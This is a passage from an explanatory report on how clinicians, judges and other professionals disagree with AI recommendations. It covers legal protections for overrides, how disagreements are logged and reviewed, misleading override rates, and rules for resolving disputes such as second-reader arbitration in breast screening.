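| Covers insurers' staff who decide on coverage | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Limits the defences of developers and hospitals | Yes | No | No |
| What a punished worker can do | Complain to the Labor Commissioner | No procedure of its own | Complain to the Labor Department or sue |

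The federal bill is stronger than AB 2575 when an employer has mixed motives. For complaints to the Labor Department, it uses the rules that protect whistleblowers in the airline industry. The nurse who overrode three alerts and was late twice would need to show only that the overrides contributed to the dismissal. The hospital would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the nurse for lateness alone.

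The federal definition also includes licensed staff who decide for an insurer what a health plan will cover, such as naviHealth's case managers if they hold a professional licence. AB 2575 protected only workers who provide direct patient care.

But the bill protects professionals who override an AI recommendation, not those who follow one. A nurse who followed a wrong alert could still be fired for it, while one who wrongly rejected a correct alert might have a claim against the hospital. That would give professionals who are unsure some reason to override, which is the reverse of the problem that the AMA's shield could create.

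The bill dates from 2025 and is not law. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

One of its provisions would bar employers from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional followed or overrode the system, which most employers now collect automatically. Employers could still study the system's own performance. The ban has an exception for malpractice or negligence cases, so a radiologist's record of overrides could be withheld from a future employer but disclosed to the lawyer of a patient whose bleed was missed.

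## How disagreements are recorded and reviewed

An override can count for or against a professional only if someone can find a record of it later. Employers, researchers and lawyers depend on what the software and the professional recorded at the time, and most records leave out information these reviewers need.

### What a full record holds

A complete record of a disagreement has six parts. The table fills them in for a radiologist who rejects a flag for a bleed.

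| Part | Example | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The software flags a bleed | Whether there was a disagreement |
| First judgment | The radiologist reads the scan as normal before seeing the flag | Whether someone who followed the software agreed with it or deferred |
| Final decision | "No bleed" | Whether the radiologist overrode the flag |
| Reason | The bright area is an artifact from the patient's movement | Why the flag seemed wrong |
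| Times | Flag opened at 10:02, report signed at 10:09 | Whether the radiologist saw the flag before signing |
| Outcome | A scan the next day shows no bleed | Who was right |

The researchers in Moscow could not tell whether the radiologists who missed 12 bleeds had ever opened the software's flags. A log of when each person opened the software's output would have shown this.

The part most often missing from records of disagreement is the professional's judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed record so that developers can use overrides to improve clinical AI. It covers the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response and action, the clinician's identity, the payment arrangement and the later outcome. Even this record omits what the clinician would have done without the recommendation.

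Suppose a radiologist and the software disagree on 100 scans. The radiologist overrides the software on 30 and defers to it on 70, and 20 of those deferrals are wrong. If the log records only the software's recommendations and the final decisions, it shows the 30 overrides, but the 70 deferrals look the same as the hundreds of scans on which the two agreed from the start. A manager looking for the radiologist's mistakes can review the overrides but will probably take the 20 wrong deferrals for errors that the radiologist and the software made independently.

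### A reason to override, a click to accept

Many hospital systems let a doctor accept a recommendation with one click but ask for a reason when the doctor overrides it. The reason is useful because an override may put the patient at risk, and the next doctor needs to know why it happened. But the requirement also acts like the flat cost in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. If giving a reason takes 30 seconds, a doctor who overrides 40 alerts in a day spends 20 minutes giving reasons.

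Hospitals have the most experience recording and reviewing disagreements with drug alerts, which warn prescribers about allergies, interactions and doses. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and involve no machine learning, but prescribers face the same choice as with an AI recommendation, whether to follow it or override it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) counted 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients in one year, or about 11 per patient. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The most common reason, chosen for 43% of the overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions".

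When people override nearly every alert, giving a reason can become a formality. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, found no recorded reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. Another 43.3% had the code "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. Staff typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

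Even when doctors honestly select a reason for overriding an alert, that reason may not describe a disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. For 650 of those overrides, nearly nine in ten, the recorded reason only postponed the decision ("will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient"). In their typed comments, some doctors disagreed with the recommendation, while others wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug or left the matter to another doctor.

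When doctors override an alert, the reason code they choose is sometimes a promise to do something later, and a hospital can't tell from the code whether they did it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts inappropriate. The most common reason, given for 44% of all the overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". A promise to monitor is also among the most common reasons in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies. To find out whether anyone monitored the patient, the hospital would have to link the code to later tests and appointments. Other codes give even less information. In the 2013 study, prescribers chose "other" for 98 overrides and explained only 18 of them.

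### Supervisors and score cutoffs

Some institutions require a second person to approve an override. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began scoring reports of suspected child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 to help hotline staff decide which families to investigate. The county made investigation the default for the highest-scoring reports, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. The extra step applied to the less cautious choice, whose errors are most likely to become public.

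*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused a scoring tool to produce some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a different arrangement in a large American city. Pretrial officers there could advise the judge to depart from the algorithm's bail recommendation if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges could override the algorithm for any reason, without approval.

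Banks keep separate counts of low-side overrides, where they approve an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and high-side overrides, where they refuse one who scored above it. In its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, told banks to monitor their overrides. If a bank approves 40 applicants below its cutoff and 6 default, it can compare that 15% default rate with the rate among borrowers just above the cutoff. It can also check whether loan officers make more exceptions for white applicants than for Black applicants with similar scores, which no single file would show. However, the bank can't find out whether the applicants it refused above the cutoff would have repaid.

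### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will require records of what high-risk systems do, but little information about the people who use them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act does not prescribe a format or specific fields. Article 12 does not mention a professional's first judgment or reason for an override. The log must identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

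Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened.

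Six months is short compared with the time a patient may have to sue, such as Germany's ordinary limitation period of three years. A hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period could delete a flag before any lawyer asked for it. But if the flag were part of the medical record, German law would require the hospital to keep it for ten years.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will cover systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that installs scan-reading software in 2027 might therefore use it for years without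 any duty under the Act to keep logs.

### When a stored output becomes evidence

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other during discovery, a stage before trial. An AI flag for a bleed is relevant to whether the radiologist should have looked again, and so are the times when the radiologist opened the flag and signed the report. A hospital that expects a lawsuit must preserve such data, and a court can penalise it if it doesn't.

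Most states protect peer review, in which doctors examine a colleague's work in confidence so that they can speak frankly. A committee's debate about why a radiologist overrode 17 AI flags would often be privileged, meaning the hospital could keep it out of court. The original flags and reports would not become privileged just because the committee had looked at them.

Courts also restrict hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. American courts generally don't treat a computer's automatic output as hearsay, because no person made the statement, but the side using it must show that the system produces accurate results. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule, Rule 707, that would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine output when no expert presents it. A doctor's typed reason for disagreeing is a person's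 statement, but a patient who sues that doctor can normally use it as evidence.

A patient's lawyer may show a jury the reason a doctor gave for overriding a warning, even if the doctor typed it in two seconds to clear the screen. An entry of "CCCC" would suggest that the doctor had ignored the warning, while "movement artifact, unchanged since March" would help the defence. A record of the radiologist's judgment before seeing the AI's flag could also help. Mock jurors were far more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag, and a real radiologist would need a record to prove having done so.

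Hospitals may respond by keeping fewer records. Routinely deleting them before any dispute arises is often lawful, but it also destroys evidence that could protect a doctor who had a good reason to override the AI or who deferred to it when it wrongly reported no problem. Deletion would not always keep AI out of the case either, because the patient's expert could run similar software on the old scan. The result would help show that the bleed was detectable, but not that the radiologist had received a warning.

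### Errors that never reach the record

For many decisions, even the most careful record will lack an outcome, a problem known as selective outcomes. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have been safe to release, whereas a tennis review shows where the ball landed whichever way the official called it.

Suppose a judge overrides the system in 200 cases, detaining 100 defendants the system would release and releasing 100 it would detain. If all 200 were released, 20 defendants in the first group and 30 in the second would miss court or commit a crime.

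| Override | Cases | Wrong overrides | Wrong overrides that anyone can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained against advice to release | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Released against advice to detain | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The judge's detentions were needless 80% of the time, while the releases went wrong only 30%. Yet a reviewer with all the court's files would find 30 wrong overrides, all of them releases. If the judge then stopped releasing anyone against advice, the visible errors would fall to zero, but 70 more harmless defendants would go to jail.

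The reviewer can't assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like the released ones. Judges try to detain the people who seem most dangerous, so the two groups may differ in ways the file doesn't show.

### Comparing judges who received similar cases

Angelova and colleagues found a way around this problem because the city assigned bail judges to shifts in rotation. Judges who worked comparable shifts received similar defendants, more or less at random. The comparison has four steps:

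1. Take all the defendants at or below a given risk score. Some judges release nearly all of them, so the misconduct rate among those judges' defendants is close to the rate if everyone in the group went free.
2. Plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, and extend the line to 100%. This gives an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom other judges detained.
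3. Repeat this for other scores, to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released 70%, 80% or 90% of all defendants, starting with the lowest scores.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step compares the judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill from leniency. If the algorithm released the roughly 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores, an estimated 13.8% would miss court or face a new arrest. A judge who also releases 80% but has a misconduct rate of 16% is choosing the wrong people to release.

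The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Defendant misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than they would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% would have seen less misconduct if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The 69% estimate has a wide margin of error.

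The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released, a lower rate than among those the judges did release. The 9% figure is rough, but it describes errors that court files could not record. Without the random assignment, the same data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

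Angelova and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm, and no clear difference in their experience, gender, race or political party. Former police officers, however, were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference in their performance seems to come from how they used other information. In the researchers' survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

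The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

A court could not use these results to decide which judges may override the algorithm. Most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, and the "high-skill" group includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of beating it. The method also assumes judges care only about preventing misconduct, as the law in that city requires. A judge who released someone so they could keep a job would look less skilled. The results were similar, though, when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

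### Second scans as a check

Doctors can sometimes check a disagreement by scanning the patient again. In the lung-clot data of Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 1,375 patients had a second scan within 30 days of a first scan that the AI had analyzed. The table shows what happened after each kind of disagreement. The published percentages and test statistics imply that the first row covers only 48 patients and the second only 26.

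| First scan | Second scan: both find a clot | Only the radiologist does | Only the AI does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist finds a clot, AI does not | 14.6% | 31.2% | 0% | 54.2% |
| AI flags a clot, radiologist rejects it | 30.8% | 3.8% | 0% | 65.4% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists' overrides of a negative AI result persist more than their rejections of a positive one. The disagreement itself did recur more often after overrides. In 31% of those cases, the radiologist again saw a clot that the AI did not, while after rejections the AI never again flagged a clot that the radiologist rejected.

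Second scans supported the radiologists' readings more often when they had rejected a flag than when they had overridden a negative result. Neither the radiologists nor the AI found a clot on the second scan in 65% of the rejected-flag cases, while the radiologists found a clot again in only 46% of the patients whose negative result they had overridden.

Neither figure measures accuracy, because the patient may have changed between the scans. A radiologist's report of a clot usually leads to treatment, so a clear scan three weeks later may mean that the treatment worked. If the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, a clot on the later scan may be new. Patients who have a second scan are also unusual. About 9% of patients with a clot that only the radiologist saw had one, compared with 3.5% of those in whom neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot.

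### One override, several causes

A reviewer who knows that an override was wrong may still not know what caused it. Singh and colleagues, who work at the clinical AI company Altitude, distinguish five causes. In most of their examples, the system advises a clinician to start a heart-failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces the risk of hospital admission.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
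|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient mentions not taking other medicines, which is not in the chart | Give the system that information |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor considers the patient's potassium level too high | Reconsider the recommendation |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Change the timing or the staffing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Tell the system about the rule, or change it |
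| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient elsewhere | Offer training and support |

Disagreements can also stem from values. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain. Staff overruled the forecasts partly because of what they saw and sensed on the spot, and partly for reasons that mattered to them as bakers but made little sense in terms of efficiency.

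All these overrides look the same in a log of final decisions. A developer who counts each one as a vote against the recommendation may withdraw good advice, an error that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians override the advice to start the drug because they lack the skill or confidence to manage it. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians with greater estimated capability. If the 35 each have a weight of 0.3 and the 15 who accept each have a weight of 1, the totals are 10.5 against and 15 in favour, so the system keeps making the recommendation.

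The same caution applies to acceptances. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, and they regard those acceptances as almost uninformative.

The proposed weighting could itself put clinicians who disagree with the model at a disadvantage. The method estimates a clinician's capability partly from how well the current model predicts that clinician's decisions. A doctor who sees something the model has not yet learned may therefore receive a low rating, which would make the doctor's later objections count for less. Singh and colleagues would check the model against patients' outcomes to prevent this, but they have not yet reported a test of the framework. If a hospital also used the ratings in performance reviews, it could penalize doctors for disagreeing before anyone knew who was right.

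### What the override rate measures

The override rate, the share of recommendations that professionals decide against, is easy to calculate from almost any log. Managers may read a low rate as proof of a good system, and critics as proof that nobody is checking the recommendations.

Suppose staff at two hospitals each override 3% of the AI's recommendations, or 30 in every 1,000, and every override corrects an error. At the first hospital, the AI is wrong 40 times in 1,000, so staff catch three-quarters of its errors and miss 10. At the second, it is wrong 150 times in 1,000, so staff catch a fifth and miss 120. Patients at the second hospital face twelve times as many uncorrected errors, even though the override rates are the same.

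The override rate also varies with who receives the recommendations. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the warnings and rheumatologists 57%. This difference may reflect the patients' prescription histories more than the doctors' attitudes. Across all specialties, doctors overrode 60% of warnings for patients with an earlier prescription for such a painkiller on file, and about 4% for everyone else.

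A high override rate can be a sign of faulty software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that asks doctors who are admitting a patient to verify the patient's medicines, but also appears by accident when an outpatient doctor opens the record. Outpatient doctors are right to dismiss it, and a manager who pressed them to override it less would not fix the fault.

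Even within one department, radiologists with opposite habits can reject AI alerts at the same rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues grouped radiologists by how often they moved the cursor over the AI's image of a suspected clot before signing the report. Those who did so for only 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both rejected about 19% of alerts, while those in between, at 26%, rejected only 9%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group may have been bypassing the AI and the 45% group examining its evidence closely.

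The override rate also does not identify the people with the best judgment. In the bail study, judges who often overrode recommendations were not clearly better or worse than those who seldom did, so penalizing frequent overrides would have punished skilled and unskilled judges alike.

If managers set a target for the override rate, it becomes even less informative. A doctor who disagrees with 12 recommendations a month but may override only 5 has to accept the other 7, and will then appear in the log to agree with the system more than before. naviHealth's reported target for nursing-home stays would have had this effect on its case managers. A minimum rate, meant to prove that people are exercising oversight, could lead staff to override a few trivial recommendations and accept the rest unread. The freelancers in Almog's study changed their behaviour without any target, because an evaluator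 would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

The override rate can also fall because the system has stopped giving advice that people used to reject. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation whose clinicians refer too few patients to heart specialists. The system learns from their overrides to suggest fewer referrals, so the clinicians override it less often. Measured agreement improves, while some patients who need a specialist never see one.

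Hospitals can learn more by rechecking a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides. Suppose a department accepts 2,000 recommendations and overrides 100. Experts recheck all 100 overrides and find 25 wrong, then recheck a random sample of 200 acceptances and find 10 wrong. The error rate is higher for overrides, at 25% against 5%, but the 2,000 acceptances probably include about 100 errors. Reviewing only the overrides would therefore find about a fifth of the department's mistakes.

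## Rules for settling a disagreement

Reviewing an override afterwards comes too late for a patient who has gone home or a defendant who is in jail. A hospital or court can instead decide beforehand what should happen when the professional and the system disagree. Most proposals amount to one of four rules. A wrong decision harms the patient or defendant under all four, so the third column shows who else bears the consequences.

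| Rule | Who decides | Who else carries the cost of an error | Added delay | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system prevails | In effect, whoever chose the system and set its cutoff | The institution and perhaps the developer | None | How often the system is wrong, where outcomes come to light |
| The professional prevails | The professional | Mostly the professional, with a contrary recommendation on file | Little | Why professionals disagree, if they record their reasons |
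| A second human decides | A colleague or a panel | Both professionals and their employer | Seconds to days | What a colleague thinks of the disputed cases |
| Priority fixed by type of case | Whoever wrote the rule | The rule's makers, if it protects those who follow it | None | Which types of case the rule gets wrong, if people report them |

The argument for letting the system prevail is that decisions should follow whichever is more reliable, the system or the professional. This rule would also remove the deviation cost, since nobody could deviate. But it would prevent every good override, which in the earlier example meant 40 to 80 correct decisions per 1,000 cases.

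Letting the professional have the final say keeps those overrides possible, but exposes the professional to the lawsuits, discipline and loss of reputation described above. It also gives little guidance. Pozzi and colleagues point out that laws and guidelines require doctors to be able to overrule AI "when necessary" but leave them to work out when that is.

### A second physician when the AI dissents

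Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. The physician in charge makes a diagnosis, and the AI system then produces its own. If the two match, the physician goes ahead. If they conflict, another physician must give an opinion.

A colleague can answer for the result as well as exchange reasons with the physician. Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss the case. They argue that the physician should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. An AI system can never take responsibility for its diagnosis. But the analogy supports a weaker conclusion than they want, because a careful physician would still give the dead colleague's opinion some weight and examine the patient again.

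Many doctors seem to like having a tie-breaker. In a survey of about 160 physicians, *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 53% said they would ask for a third opinion if they disagreed with an equally accurate AI. If the AI were more accurate than physicians, 68% would ask for one, and only 11% would favour the AI's opinion.

Using a second physician as a tie-breaker is better than always following the system only if that physician is right in more of the disputed cases than the system is. In the earlier example, the system was right in 69% of disagreements if errors were independent and 78% if they overlapped. Disputed cases tend to be difficult, so a physician who is right 80% of the time overall could easily fall short of those figures.

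The rule also requires a call to a colleague for every disagreement, so a busy physician can save time by agreeing with the AI. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, foresee physicians looking at the AI's diagnosis first and then finding a way to justify the same one. To prevent this, they suggest relying on professional ethics and on software that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis. Even then, a physician who saw a conflict could drop the original diagnosis, unless the software called the colleague automatically.

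Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. They would not apply it where there are no doctors and an AI's diagnosis may be the only one a patient can get.

### When agreement goes unchecked

Under the rule of disagreement, nobody rechecks a case on which the physician and the AI agree. In the example, both are wrong in 20 cases per 1,000 if their errors are independent and in 60 if their errors overlap. Even a second physician who never made a mistake could therefore raise accuracy only to 98% or 94%, respectively.

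Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to this asymmetry. A physician and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a physician who treats the AI's output as confirmation should be able to explain why it is. They argue that if disagreement calls for a second physician, agreement does too. The second physician would then see all 1,000 cases, not just the 180 or 260 disputed ones. Diagnosis would take longer than it did without AI, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

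Agreement between a physician and an AI is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, but it is still evidence. In the example, the first physician is wrong in 69% to 78% of the disputed cases and in only 3% to 7% of the cases where the two agree. A hospital with a limited number of second opinions will therefore correct more errors by using most of them on disputes. It can use a few on a random sample of agreements to estimate how many shared errors it is missing.

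### Meaningful disagreements

*I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, a later paper by Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), distinguishes three kinds of conflict using the cases of three patients examined for breast cancer.

- A physician copies down the wrong treatment history and plans a first course of treatment, while the system correctly refers to an earlier one. This is a mistake by the physician.
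- The system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. This is a malfunction.
- The physician sees no cancer and the system reports an early one. Neither has made an obvious error, and the physician can see how the system might have reached its result. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement.

When a disagreement comes from a mistake or a malfunction, the remedy is simply to find the error and go with the side that did not make it. In a meaningful disagreement, Kempt and colleagues let the physician break the tie without requiring a second physician. They do require the physician to have reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis, just as for rejecting a colleague's. If the decision turns out badly, they regard that as the physician's "prerogative to be wrong".

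One proposal holds that physicians should be able to disagree with the system without fearing blame for an honest error. Yet it also suggests that a physician deserves less blame for a wrong diagnosis when the system agreed with it. These positions are hard to combine. If the system's agreement reduces the blame for an error, the same error carries more blame when the physician disagreed with the system, and this extra blame is a deviation cost.

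The categories are also easier to apply afterwards than during the disagreement. A physician who has copied the wrong patient history doesn't know it, and may mistake the conflict for a meaningful disagreement. A colleague who opened the file would probably notice the error, so a second opinion is still useful when the physician sees no error on either side.

### The patient with a small lung clot

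Pozzi and colleagues chose a treatment decision for their case, Dr. Parker's patient with the lung clot, because it may have no right answer, whereas a diagnosis usually has one. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but for clots this small in people who bleed easily, guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The imagined system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr. Parker prefers monitoring. The system performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years.

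Pozzi and colleagues find fault with each of the usual ways to settle this:

- **Deferring to the system.** Researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is, and accuracy is in any case a poor measure of a treatment recommendation, which also has to suit the patient.
- **Overruling it.** Dr. Parker would lose a useful prompt to reconsider. Overruling a machine can also be dangerous. In 2015 staff at the Alton Towers theme park overrode a computerized safety system on the Smiler roller coaster, and the crash seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented.
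- **Asking a second doctor.** The treatment works only if the patient gets it promptly. The second doctor might also favour a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug, and then there would be three views to reconcile.

All three approaches assume that one side must be right. But Dr. Parker's reading of the scan may match the system's, and both may be equally cautious, one guarding against a worse clot and the other against a bleed. Suppose their risk estimates, shown in the table, also match. The last three columns total the risks, weighting a bleed the same as harm from the clot, half as much, or a quarter as much. Lower totals are better.

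| Treatment | Harm from the clot | Added risk of a bleed | Full weight | Half weight | Quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 3% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Short course of blood thinners | 2% | 1.5% | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.4 |
| Full dose | 1% | 4% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Monitoring is best for a patient who considers a bleed as bad as the clot, and the full dose is best for one who considers it a quarter as bad. For patients in between, the best choice is the short course, the compromise mentioned earlier. Neither a more accurate system nor a second doctor would change this.

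The patient could settle the disagreement. Berz warns that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and an AI system when they are not equipped to assess either. That is a good reason not to ask this patient whether the risk from the clot is 3%, but the doctor can still ask how much they would mind a bleed.

Disagreements about facts are different because evidence can help settle them. Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach complaint and would arrange outpatient follow-up, while the AI system flags a probable heart problem and advises admission. One of them may be wrong, and cardiac tests could help show which. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open how doctors should decide which disagreements need resolving.

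### Deciding without time to deliberate

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not adopt one standard procedure for every disagreement. They list other responses, such as repeating a test, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. Most of these take time, and clinicians still have to choose one treatment, even when they don't need to decide whether the professional or the AI was right.

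A clinician who must act now can ask what the disagreement is about. If the patient's wishes explain it, those wishes should decide. If the clinician knows something important that the system never received, that may justify an override. If neither is true and the system has a good record with similar patients, its recommendation deserves more weight than the clinician's unease. When doubt remains, the step that is easiest to reverse may be the better choice. For example, a clinician can stop a short course of blood thinners if the patient starts to bleed, or begin one if the clot grows, but cannot take back a clot-dissolving drug.

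Judging each case separately leaves the clinician more exposed. A doctor who followed a hospital's protocol can point to it after a bad outcome, whereas Dr. Parker could point only to a judgment that the system contradicted. Dr. Parker's main protection would be a note made at the time, recording what the disagreement was about and what the patient wanted.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening shows how the second-human rule works on a large scale. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree about recalling the woman for further tests, one or more others arbitrate. Some centres arbitrate every proposed recall. Researchers have tested replacing the second reader with an AI system.

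*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to them. The women's later records showed who had cancer, including cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, usually three years later. The following numbers of correct AI flags are rough estimates based on the published rates.

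| When the cancer came to light | Cancers the AI flagged | Flags the arbitrators rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At this screening | About 332 | 13 |
| Between screenings | About 37 | 28 |
| At the next screening | About 68 | 52 |

The arbitrators rejected 93 correct flags, about a fifth of the total. They accepted nearly all the flags for cancers that the original screening had found, but rejected three-quarters of the flags that could have given an earlier warning. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 9% and 6%.

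Not all 93 rejections can fairly be called errors of judgment. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of these cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. An arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious inside the mark was right about that spot. The arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of the 3,124 false AI flags they saw, so about 96% of their rejections were correct, the same proportion as for the disputed flags in Moscow.

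Replacing a reader with AI saved time even though it produced more disputes. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Similarly, in the simulation in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, arbitration rose by 60% and reading time fell by 32%.

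Warren's arbitrators knew that their decisions could not affect anyone's care. Decisions did affect care in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), which followed 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Human readers first decided whether to recall each woman without seeing the AI's output. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 cases in which the human readers had decided against a recall but the AI recommended one. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine reading had found.

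Most of these extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. In more than half of the dismissals, the readers had compared the images with earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. The AI had not used those earlier mammograms, so the readers often had a good reason to reject its flag. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags were right, because three years of follow-up data are not available.

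The Aberdeen data are also relevant to the worry about unchecked agreement. De Vries and colleagues simulated a version in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader agreed that no recall was needed. This arrangement, which is close to Kempt and Nagel's rule, would have cut the human workload by 37% and still found all 106 cancers. On this evidence, skipping the second human reader when the first agrees with the AI loses little, though the simulation can't count cancers that both human readers and the AI missed.

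Germany has tried giving radiologists a chance to reconsider when an AI disagrees with them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they had read a scan as normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus meeting, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Those 20 women benefited from their radiologists' disagreement with the AI, but for each of them, about 94 other women were recalled needlessly.

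The recall rate for AI flags may be low because AI flags scans whose signs of cancer are harder for a radiologist to see, not necessarily because arbitrators distrust the software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that researchers on ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, offered this explanation. More evidence will come from a trial that England launched in November 2026, which should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

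### Why pilots follow the machine

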